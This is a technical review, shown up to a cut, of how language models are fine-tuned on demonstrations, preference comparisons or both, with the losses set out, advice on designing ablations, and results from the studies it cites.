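# Training Language Models on Demonstrations, Preferences or Both: What the Ablations Show

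## Demonstrations, comparisons and the ways to combine them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large set of documents. This pretraining gives the model broad knowledge and the ability to write fluently, but does not particularly incline it to answer questions helpfully. Developers therefore add a second stage, called fine-tuning or post-training, on a much smaller dataset that shows what people want from an answer.

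After pretraining, developers train language models mainly on two kinds of data. A demonstration is a prompt with one example answer for the model to learn from, written by a person or a stronger model. A preference comparison is a prompt with two answers and a label marking the better one. In mathematics and programming, developers can often skip both and reward the model whenever a program confirms its result. Most other tasks have no such check, so developers rely on demonstrations, comparisons or both. Researchers have compared these options using datasets that range from four examples to hundreds of thousands.

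Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics of the field, illustrate demonstrations and comparisons with one prompt, in which a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration pairs the prompt with a single answer, which recommends a polite acknowledgement and a reasonable explanation and includes a short sample reply. The comparison adds a second answer, "Just say you were busy and didn't have time", and a label marking the polite answer as better.

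Removing the worse answer from a comparison leaves data in the format of a demonstration, and adding a worse answer to a demonstration turns it into a comparison. Researchers do both, which causes much of the confusion about "combined" training, because the converted data may differ in content from data collected in that format. A comparison label records only that one answer beat another, and both may be poor. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors write demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts. For another 33,000 or so, contractors ranked answers from OpenAI's models, mostly models already trained on demonstrations. Each ranking covered four to nine answers and so yielded between 6 and 36 pairs, which is why the number of comparisons can differ widely from the number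 of prompts.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{demo}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

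where $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{demo}}$ is the set of demonstrations and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The loss falls as the demonstrated answers become more probable, so training pushes up every token in them. Nothing in the formula pushes any particular answer down. The other answers lose probability only because all probabilities must sum to one, and the loss makes no distinction between a near miss and a harmful reply.

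*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that SFT is a form of what roboticists call behaviour cloning. The classic worry about cloning is that one mistake takes the learner into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes more mistakes, so the worst-case error grows with the square of the task's length. Zeng and colleagues cite newer theory in which minimising the loss exactly avoids this problem, though nobody can guarantee an exact minimum for a neural network.

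### Reward models and RLHF

Comparisons need a different loss, because a rater supplies only an ordering. A reward model is a network with weights $\phi$ that gives each answer a score, $r_\phi(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, ties the chance that one answer beats another to the difference of their scores. The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pref}}}\big[-\log \sigma(d)\big],\qquad d = r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l).$$

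Here $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the better ("winning") answer, $y_l$ the worse ("losing") one and $d$ the better answer's lead in score. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns this lead into the probability that $y_w$ is preferred. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Training raises the score of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. The effect is strongest on pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order and fades on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

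Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The model also assumes that all raters share one scale, which can fail. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, three raters each rank answers A, B and C consistently, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences.

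Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to write answers that score well:

$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The notation $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the model writes the answers itself. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed model, usually the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model in training has moved from the reference, as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Training makes answers that score well more likely and answers that score badly less likely, while the penalty keeps the model close to the reference. Ouyang and colleagues,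 who used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), added the penalty because a model can learn to exploit the errors of its reward model.

The ideal solution of this problem has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The optimal model's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's score. An answer with zero probability under the reference model therefore stays at zero, however high its score.

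### Direct preference optimization

The method of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Its derivation runs the ideal solution backwards. Solved for the reward, the formula gives $r_\phi(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the difference can go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$:

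$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pref}}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The gain $g(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far training has raised an answer's probability above the reference model's. The loss depends only on the difference between the better answer's gain and the worse answer's, and it falls as that difference grows. It can therefore fall while the better answer becomes less probable, if the worse answer's probability drops by a larger factor. Zeng and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the reference model splits its probability between answers A and B and never gives C, and the data contain a single comparison, in which A is preferred to B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once B has lost all its probability, even if much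 of that probability has gone to C, which does not appear in the data. The RLHF objective keeps C's probability at zero.

Papers use different reference models for DPO, which affects what the trained model has learned from. The original recipe uses the SFT model or, if there is none, a model first fitted to the better answers in the comparisons. For runs in sequence, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses a frozen copy of whatever checkpoint DPO starts from. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) uses the base model, before any of the study's own training, as the reference for ordinary DPO. Some texts, including Sun and van der Schaar's review and *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), print the loss without a reference model. Taken literally, this is DPO with a reference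 that gives every answer the same probability.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns a reward model from demonstrations instead of comparisons, by inferring a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is the best choice. In each round, the language model answers the same prompts as the demonstrator, a training step raises the scores of the demonstrated answers and lowers those of the model's own, and the model then trains against the new scores. The reward stops changing once the model's answers score as well as the demonstrations on average. SFT copies the demonstrated answers, whereas IRL produces a score that also applies to answers nobody demonstrated, so its supporters expect it to generalise better. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a whole training method on this idea without any human comparisons.

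### Four ways to use both

The oldest and most common way to combine the two kinds of data is to run SFT on demonstrations and then preference training on the resulting model. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play video games by first imitating a human player and then learning from judgements between pairs of short clips of play. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same order to general instruction-following, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes SFT as the typical first stage. In the formula for $\pi^*$, the demonstrations shape the reference model and only the comparisons shape the reward. The final model multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that increases with the reward.

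Another way is to add a demonstration term to the preference loss, so that one training run lowers both:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the demonstrations count. The SFT term directly raises the probability of the demonstrated answers, whereas DPO only raises the probability of better answers relative to worse ones. Zeng, Viano and colleagues call this combination, with separate demonstrations, Regularized Preference Optimization. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) instead applies the SFT term to the better answers in the comparisons. This adds no new data and serves only to keep those answers from losing probability.

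Developers can also fit one reward model to both kinds of data. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object to training on demonstrations first and comparisons second because the reward model ignores the preferences implicit in the demonstrations, which hurts most when comparisons are scarce. They instead train the reward model both to score the better answer in each comparison above the worse one and to explain the demonstrations, as in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The language model is trained to maximize that reward model's score.

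The last way to combine the two is to turn demonstrations into synthetic comparisons, by ranking each one above the model's own answer to the same prompt, and pool them with comparisons from raters. Ibarz and colleagues also did this, matching each clip in their first batch of pairs with a random clip of expert play and labelling the expert's clip as better, so each pair a rater judged produced two more that no rater had to judge. This overlaps with a shared reward model, since IRL already compares demonstrations with the model's own answers, but synthetic pairs have the same format as any others, so DPO can train on them unchanged. The method assumes that the demonstration is the better answer, which no rater has checked.

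### What the labels mean

An experiment on these methods needs at least three arms, or training conditions. What each arm contains depends on the way of combining.

| Way of combining | Demonstration-only | Preference-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | SFT, then stop | RLHF or DPO straight from the pretrained model | SFT, then RLHF or DPO |
| Demonstration term | The SFT term alone | The DPO term alone ($\lambda=0$) | Both terms |
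| One reward model | Reward from demonstrations, by IRL | Reward from comparisons, as in RLHF | One reward from both |
| Synthetic comparisons | Synthetic pairs alone | Raters' pairs alone | Both sets in one pool |

An arm can use a preference loss and still train only on demonstrations, so the loss alone doesn't determine which column it belongs in. The Arabic study uses DITTO, which builds comparisons from a few demonstrations and the model's earlier and current answers, then trains on them with DPO. No rater compares the answers, so this is demonstration-only training with a preference loss. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction* has arms for SFT only, DPO only and the two in sequence. On its text-generation task, each DPO pair has a reference text as the preferred answer and the model's own continuation as the rejected one, so the "DPO-only" arm also learns from demonstrations.

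"Combined" is also ambiguous. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) runs SFT and then DPO, taking the SFT examples from the better answers in the same pairs that DPO uses. This design can compare two uses of one data set, but it cannot show what a separate set of demonstrations would add. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, collected their demonstrations separately.

The starting checkpoint can also make it unclear whether a run counts as preference-only. Zeng, Viano and colleagues class DPO as preference-only when they describe their experiments, but as using both kinds of data in their overview of methods. Both labels are defensible, because their DPO runs train on comparisons alone but start from a model that had already been through SFT on a large set of demonstrations. A strict preference-only arm needs a model that has seen no demonstrations of the task at any stage, including the training of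 its starting checkpoint. The "no demos" agent in the Atari work met that standard.

If a combined arm beats only the weaker of the two single arms, a developer could do at least as well by training on the stronger kind of data alone. The question for every experiment is therefore at which data sizes and qualities the combined arm beats the better single arm.

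## How to set up a comparison that can answer the question

Three arms (demonstrations only, comparisons only, and both) are enough to show whether combined training beats either kind of data alone. Measuring how much each kind contributed requires at least a fourth arm with no further training, whose score can be subtracted from the others. Statisticians call this four-arm setup a 2×2 factorial design because each of two ingredients is either present or absent. Medical researchers use it to test two treatments in one trial.

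Ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient at a time, often lack one of these arms. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares a base model, an SFT model and an SFT-then-DPO model in pairs. On one team's own 50 prompts, the SFT-then-DPO model beat the base model 64 per cent of the time and lost 2 per cent, with ties or joint failures on the rest. The SFT-only model had the same record against the base model. In the direct comparison between the two tuned models, SFT then DPO won 12 per cent and SFT alone won 10 per cent, so DPO added almost nothing on these prompts. These pairings also include no DPO-only model, so they cannot show what SFT added to DPO.

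Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, left out a different arm, the pretrained model without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned that model, Mistral 7B, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and on comparisons that GPT-4 had scored. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades chat answers from 1 to 10, DPO alone reached 4.76, SFT alone 6.64 and SFT followed by DPO 7.00. They concluded that models without SFT are "not able to learn at all from feedback". Without a score for Mistral before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether 4.76 is a failure to learn or a large gain from a low start. In their example, the DPO-only model solved a riddle about overtaking a runner correctly, then kept printing empty chat-format markers instead of stopping. At least some of its low score therefore reflects a failure to learn the chat format, which demonstrations teach directly.

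### A preference-only arm that has seen the demonstrations

The most common flaw in the literature is starting a "preference-only" arm from an SFT model. The experiment then tests what preference training adds after SFT, instead of what it does without SFT. The DPO-only arm in *Zephyr* avoids this flaw because it starts from a pretrained model.

If every arm starts from a model tuned on the demonstrations $D$, the "preference-only" arm then trains on the comparisons $P$, and the combined arm trains on $P$ and $D$ together, the difference between the two arms measures only what a second use of $D$ adds. That difference could be zero even if the first use of $D$ produced most of the gains. A positive difference may mean only that preference training had undone some of what SFT taught and that repeating the demonstrations restored it. Li and colleagues' 7B experiments have this structure.

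One practical reason to start this way is that DPO often works badly on a raw pretrained model. In the experiments of *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026), DPO alone often failed to beat a large SFT model. But the difficulty depends on the loss. *KTO* (2024) introduced a method that trains on answers marked individually as good or bad instead of on pairs. Without SFT, DPO models rambled, invented whole conversations and gave much longer answers. KTO kept answers at roughly their old length, and at 13 and 30 billion weights, KTO alone was competitive with SFT followed by KTO. *Insights into Alignment* (2024) reported similar results for dialogue with Mistral 7B. Starting from the pretrained model, DPO and a variant called IPO scored below SFT, while KTO and another preference loss, CPO, roughly matched it. An ablation whose only strict preference-only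 arm uses DPO can therefore make demonstrations look more necessary than they are.

A general-purpose chat model is an intermediate case because it has already learned from demonstrations, though perhaps none of the task under study. Starting every arm from such a model is reasonable and often matches the developer's situation, but the comparison then measures what task demonstrations add to a model that already follows instructions.

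### Keeping the rest equal

The combined arm usually sees more data. If a team has 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, the combined arm gets 20,000 examples and each of the other arms gets 10,000, so the combined arm might do better only because it has more data. One remedy is to give every arm the same data collection budget or the same number of examples. With 10,000 examples per arm, the combined arm could get 5,000 of each type. The prompts should match too, or the combined arm may benefit from covering more kinds of request.

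Another remedy is to give the demonstration arm the preferred answers from the comparisons as extra demonstrations. Tunstall and colleagues ran this control, and the extra SFT lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 6.19. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), SFT on the preferred answers alone reached about a tenth or less of DPO's win rate on Mistral 7B, and a little over half of it on Llama 3 8B. Both results are evidence against the idea that preference training helps only by showing the model more good text. But both experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset built for ranking answers, and its preferred answers may make poor demonstrations, so the results don't show what good extra demonstrations would do.

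The new answers that a model generates during training are easier to overlook. A combined arm that uses reinforcement learning trains on them, while an SFT-only arm trains only on a fixed dataset. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) avoids this problem by using only preference methods that work from a fixed dataset, so every run trains on exactly the same data.

Compute can differ between arms even without new answers. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, the SFT-only arm trained for ten epochs (passes through the data), while the best combined arm trained for nine epochs of SFT and six of DPO. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), which studies a recommendation system, describes a stricter design in which each of the eight combinations of three training components trains independently with the same total optimization budget.

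Tuning effort needs the same care. Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran DPO over a dense grid of settings and found that the best learning rate, the size of each training step, changed with model size, and that good settings for one dataset did not carry over to another. Reusing settings can therefore distort an ablation. In the GPT-2 experiments in the *Empirical Study*, Feng and Yang tuned DPO from a nearly finished SFT checkpoint, where the smallest learning rate did best, and then used the same settings for the DPO-only arm. That rate may well be too low for a model that still has the whole task to learn. On judging whether two questions mean the same thing, DPO alone reached 89.46 per cent accuracy, SFT alone 89.87 and the two in sequence 90.05, with one run each. Better tuning could plausibly close gaps that small. A simpler explanation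 for the close results is that each preference pair set the correct label against the incorrect one on a yes-or-no question, and so carried the same information as the demonstration.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used a fairer procedure, trying four learning rates and two values of $\beta$ for every dataset. It then ran the best configuration with five random seeds and counted only the best run. This is fair against Tülu 3, whose developers also pick the best of several runs, but it would be unfair against a model that was trained only once.

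### One ablation worked through

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, ran all four arms on a task with checkable answers. Dynamic programming solves problems that involve a series of decisions, such as how much stock to order each month when demand is uncertain. Their model reads a problem in plain English, formulates it mathematically and writes code to solve it. The test has 132 textbook problems, each with one numerical answer.

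Every arm started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model already tuned to follow instructions. GPT-4o generated about 113,000 worked solutions for SFT. The SFT model then attempted about 8,100 problems repeatedly. Its code was run, and correct attempts were paired with incorrect ones to make the comparisons. The percentages below correspond to whole numbers of problems.

| Arm | Problems solved (of 132) | Accuracy | Gain over untrained |
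|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12 | 9.1% | – |
| SFT only | 45 | 34.1% | 25.0 points |
| DPO only | 25 | 18.9% | 9.8 points |
| SFT, then DPO | 53 | 40.2% | 31.1 points |

The combination is the best arm and leads the better single arm by 6.1 points. If the separate gains simply added up, though, it would have reached 9.1 + 25.0 + 9.8 = 43.9 per cent. The shortfall is the interaction. Write $M_{dp}$ for the score of an arm, with $d=1$ if it trained on demonstrations and $p=1$ if it trained on comparisons. Then

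$$I = M_{11}-M_{10}-M_{01}+M_{00} = 40.2-34.1-18.9+9.1 = -3.7.$$

An interaction of zero means that each kind of data adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. If the interaction is positive, each adds more when the other is present, and if it is negative, each adds less, for instance because both teach some of the same things. Here DPO added 9.8 points to the untrained model but only 6.1 to the SFT model, and the difference between those gains is again −3.7.

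The choice to combine should depend on whether the combination beats the better single arm, not on the sign of $I$. Here $I$ is negative, yet the combination wins. $I$ can also be positive when the combination loses. With scores of 10 untrained, 50 for demonstrations, 5 for comparisons and 48 for both, $I$ is +3, but demonstrations alone score higher than the combination. The interaction only helps explain where a lead over the better single arm comes from.

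Whether two treatments interact also depends on the scale. Walter and Belo (2023) explain in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* that treatments with no interaction on an additive scale will interact on a multiplicative one. Zhou and colleagues also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model write several answers to each prompt and favours those scoring above the group's average. GRPO alone reached 23.5 per cent, and SFT followed by GRPO reached 58.3. On the additive scale, the interaction is +9.8 percentage points. In ratios, SFT multiplies the untrained accuracy by about 3.7 and GRPO by about 2.6, which together would predict 88 per cent. The combination falls well short of that, so a claim of "synergy" means little unless it specifies the scale.

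The GRPO arm also has the generation problem. GRPO beat DPO by 18 points after SFT, but the gap cannot be attributed to the algorithm alone. GRPO trained on fresh answers scored by a program, which gave partial credit for code that ran, and it took about eight times as long on the same hardware.

The demonstration arm had about fourteen times as many problems as the DPO arm, so their gains of 25.0 and 9.8 points don't show whether one demonstration helps more than one comparison. Worked solutions to some 8,000 of the DPO problems also appear to be among the demonstrations, so the DPO data would add little new material to the combined arm. Zhou and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for all variants, which is simpler than tuning each arm but less fair.

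The most serious problem is that the SFT model wrote the answers in the preference pairs. Zhou and colleagues state that all variants used identical datasets, so the "DPO only" model appears to have trained on answers from a model that had already learned from the demonstrations. Some of its 9.8-point gain probably comes from those demonstrations. A true DPO-only arm would need pairs written by the untrained model, which solves only 9 per cent of the test problems and would seldom supply a correct answer. It would probably score lower, and if it scored below 15.2 per cent, the interaction would turn positive. Even without this doubt, the measured interaction of −3.7 points amounts to only five problems, too few to be confident of the sign.

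Splitting the test by difficulty shows more clearly where DPO helped. SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO each solved nine of the 42 hard problems. The eight additional problems solved with DPO were all from the easy set.

### Atari, 2018

The design comes from outside language modelling. Ibarz and colleagues used most of it in 2018 to train agents on nine Atari games, and their results are useful as history because they show both outcomes clearly. One arm only imitated an expert player's demonstrations, another learned only from judgements comparing clips of play, and a third used both. A fourth used both and also turned the demonstrations into automatically labelled pairs. They ran each arm that used judgements three times at each of four label counts: 6,800, and a half, a quarter and a sixth of that number. To pool the games, they used a scale where 0 was random play, which stood in for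 an untrained arm, and 1 was the best result in that game.

Adding preference judgements to demonstrations beat imitation alone in six games at every label count. In Private Eye, it made performance much worse unless the demonstrations were also used to supply labels.

Adding demonstrations to judgements helped greatly in four games: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, agents trained on demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outperformed agents trained on 6,800 labels alone. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from judgements alone made no progress. These games award points rarely, so an agent that starts by playing at random almost never does anything useful, and a judge comparing two of its clips has no reason to prefer either. Demonstrations take the agent to parts of the game where a judge can tell good play from bad. In Montezuma's Revenge,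 adding judgements to imitation improved on imitation alone, even though judgements had no benefit by themselves, so the interaction between the two was positive.

Demonstrations made no significant difference in Beamrider, Breakout or Pong, and they lowered the score in Enduro. The Enduro expert averaged 641 points. Agents trained on 6,800 judgements without demonstrations reached about 1,600, while those that also had demonstrations and automatic labels reached about 1,200. More feedback raised the Enduro score only when the agent had no demonstrations, apparently because the demonstrations kept pulling the agent back towards weaker play.

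Ibarz and colleagues also converted both kinds of data into human hours. At 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours, while the five demonstrated episodes of Montezuma's Revenge amount to about 20 minutes of play. By this measure, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. This excludes the time it takes to become an expert player.

Two features of the Atari experiments limit how far their results apply to language models. In most runs, a program chose the clip with the higher game score, so the preference labels matched the final test by construction. With human judges, results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beamrider. A pretrained language model also starts far from random play, so it needs demonstrations less to find a decent answer. The dynamic-programming task may be closer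 to Montezuma's Revenge, because the untrained model rarely found a correct solution to learn from.

### Checklist for reading an ablation table

1. Find all four arms. If the untrained score is missing, nobody can compute the separate gains or the interaction.
2. Trace the preference-only arm back to its starting checkpoint, and find out which model wrote the answers in its pairs. Demonstrations can get in by either route.
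3. Count the examples and distinct prompts behind each arm. If the combined arm has more, look for a control with equal data or equal cost.
4. Check whether any arm wrote and scored new answers during training, and compare training time.
5. Compare tuning: how many settings did each arm get, from which checkpoint, and how many runs did the winner have?
6. Subtract the better single arm from the combined arm. Then compute the interaction and note the scale.
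7. Convert the lead into a number of test items, and look at the results by task before trusting an average.

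## How to split an annotation budget between the two kinds of data

Most developers have a fixed annotation budget and must choose how many demonstrations and how many comparisons to buy. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter tested that choice directly in more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. They trained pretrained models on between 100 and 20,000 examples, of which 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent were demonstrations and the rest were comparisons. In each mixed run, they used SFT on the demonstrations and then DPO on the comparisons. A 25 per cent share of 10,000 examples, for instance, meant 2,500 demonstrations and 7,500 comparisons.

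The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and versions with between 1 and 3 billion weights served as a check. There were four tasks:

| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | Summaries from Reddit | Human choices between summaries | Win rate against the Reddit summary, with GPT-4o as judge |
| Helpful answers | The best-rated answer to each prompt | The best-rated answer against the worst-rated | Win rate against reference answers, with GPT-4o as judge |
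| Following precise instructions | Synthetic answers that obey set constraints | Synthetic pairs of the same kind | Share of instructions followed on the IFEval test |
| School mathematics | GPT-4o's worked solutions, checked for the right answer | A small model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | Accuracy on the GSM8K test |

The design avoids several flaws that make ablations hard to interpret. Every arm in a comparison gets the same number of examples. Within a task, demonstrations and preferences both come from people or both come from models. No prompt appears in both kinds of data, because early experiments that reused prompts gave worse results. The untuned model provides a baseline score, so all four arms are present.

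### Which split did best at each size

Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone scored best, so a developer who can afford only a few hundred examples should buy demonstrations. Above that size, runs that included comparisons scored higher, and larger shares of comparisons tended to do better as the budget grew. One demonstration to three comparisons was often the best mixture, but removing the demonstrations altogether lowered the scores. The pattern was similar when Raghavendra and colleagues replaced DPO with KTO. Small gaps between neighbouring splits are weak evidence, since each win rate was measured on only 500 prompts.

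The split could matter as much as the size of the budget. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples, 25 per cent of them demonstrations (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons), did about as well as 20,000 examples, 75 per cent of them demonstrations (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons). The larger set contains more of both kinds, so the result can't simply mean that a comparison is worth more than a demonstration. Either the extra demonstrations added almost nothing, or training on so many of them left a model that gained less from its comparisons. Repetition may explain part of the mathematics result, because GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems and 15,000 worked solutions must cover many of them more than once.

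Mathematics also gave the weakest case for combining, since even the best split beat SFT alone only modestly. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to produce formal reasoning that a program can check, found something similar when it added DPO after SFT. DPO mainly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve. With a 4-billion-weight model, the SFT and DPO versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. Another 25 were solved only by the DPO version and 8 only by the SFT version. With a 27-billion-weight model, DPO raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points but added only seven newly solved problems.

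### Why DPO fails from a cold start

The runs with no demonstrations, a preference-only arm that most studies lack, performed poorly. Applying DPO directly to the pretrained 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models brought little or no improvement on any task. With enough comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter model improved at summarization and instruction following, but only slightly at mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem.

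They then looked for the smallest number of demonstrations that would fix it by training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples, of which 1,000, 100 or none were demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations rose, instruction following improved gradually and mathematical performance improved sharply. Giving less than 10 per cent of the budget to demonstrations raised results on tests like GSM8K by 15 to 20 per cent. KTO needed the demonstrations too, although it works better than DPO on untuned models in dialogue.

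The answer format helps explain the mathematics result. The training data use worked solutions, with lines labelled "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and the final number on its own line. The untuned model, which is DPO's reference model in this arm, often answers in a single word or phrase, even when its standing instructions specify the format. It therefore assigns very low probability to a worked solution in this format.

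The comparisons do little to make the format more probable. A Llama 3.1 8B model that had already trained on 1,000 mathematics demonstrations wrote the answers in the pairs, so in many pairs both answers probably begin with "Step 1:". DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' gains $g$ over the reference model. Suppose that the answers share an opening $s$ and then continue as $r_w$ and $r_l$. Each gain splits into a part for the opening and a part for the continuation:

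$$g(y_w)-g(y_l)=\big[g(s)+g(r_w\mid s)\big]-\big[g(s)+g(r_l\mid s)\big]=g(r_w\mid s)-g(r_l\mid s).$$

The opening cancels, so the loss doesn't directly train the model to start with "Step 1:". It trains the model to prefer the better continuation after that opening, but the untuned model seldom writes the opening. The scoring rules don't always favour the format either. GPT-4o scored a correct solution in the wrong format 4 out of 5, and a wrong solution in the right format 3.

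Raghavendra and colleagues put more weight on distance from the reference model, suggesting that the step-by-step format is so far from the untuned model's usual output that DPO's penalty for moving away hinders learning. The parameter $\beta$ sets this penalty. For the loss to assign an 88 per cent probability to the better answer being preferred, $\beta$ times the difference in gains must equal 2. That requires a difference of 20 at their usual $\beta$ of 0.1 and 40 at 0.05, so a lower $\beta$ leaves the model freer to move away from the reference.

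They tested this by running DPO on the untuned model with lower values of $\beta$. Mathematics scores rose only slightly, so the penalty can be only part of the problem. That fits the algebra above, since a lower $\beta$ still acts only on differences between the two answers. The training settings may also have hurt this arm, because its learning rate was a tenth of the SFT rate and 10,000 pairs gave it only 1,250 training steps.

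Demonstrations solve the format problem because SFT directly raises the probability of the words "Step 1:". After about 1,000 demonstrations, the model writes in the required format and becomes DPO's reference model. Both answers in a typical pair are now plausible under the reference, so DPO can teach the model to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones.

To check this account, Raghavendra and colleagues read each model's answers to 50 random GSM8K questions. They marked whether the final number was right, whether the answer showed step-by-step reasoning, and whether it followed the exact format, but not whether the steps made sense. After 10,000 comparisons and no demonstrations, the model showed some step-by-step reasoning, but it had not learned the format and its accuracy had not meaningfully improved. Replacing 1,000 of the comparisons with demonstrations fixed the format and greatly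 improved accuracy. The difference was large enough to see in 50 answers, though a sample that size is too small to measure small differences.

Answer lengths followed the same pattern. The training solutions averaged 457 characters and the untuned model's answers 289. DPO alone raised the average to 568, often because the model rambled, while training on 1,000 demonstrations and then 9,000 comparisons gave an average of 446.

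One test question asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs five dollars more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The untuned model just answered $200. After training on 10,000 comparisons, the model wrote numbered lines but got stuck repeating "38 + 0". After 1,000 demonstrations, it followed the format exactly but subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them, and answered $94. With 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, it answered $104.

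Training on comparisons alone may not work, even if the starting model already follows instructions. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Gemma models on a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, then compared each with its starting model on 800 test cases. Ignoring ties, the models trained with DPO alone won 46.9 per cent of the time for Qwen and 47.1 per cent for Gemma, which shows no detectable improvement. There were 344 ties for Qwen and 507 for Gemma, which suggests that DPO had barely changed either model.

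| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO alone | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |

The combined arm leads SFT alone by about three points with Qwen and four with Gemma. Those leads are uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval for the combined Gemma result runs from 49.9 to 58.5 per cent. These models could already format an answer, so poor formatting can't explain why DPO alone had so little effect.

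Some researchers now design around the cold start. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* begins all five of its training paths with SFT, because the later stages need a model that puts an option number where the answer should go. This is sensible, but it means none of the five paths shows the effect of comparisons alone.

### What the examples cost

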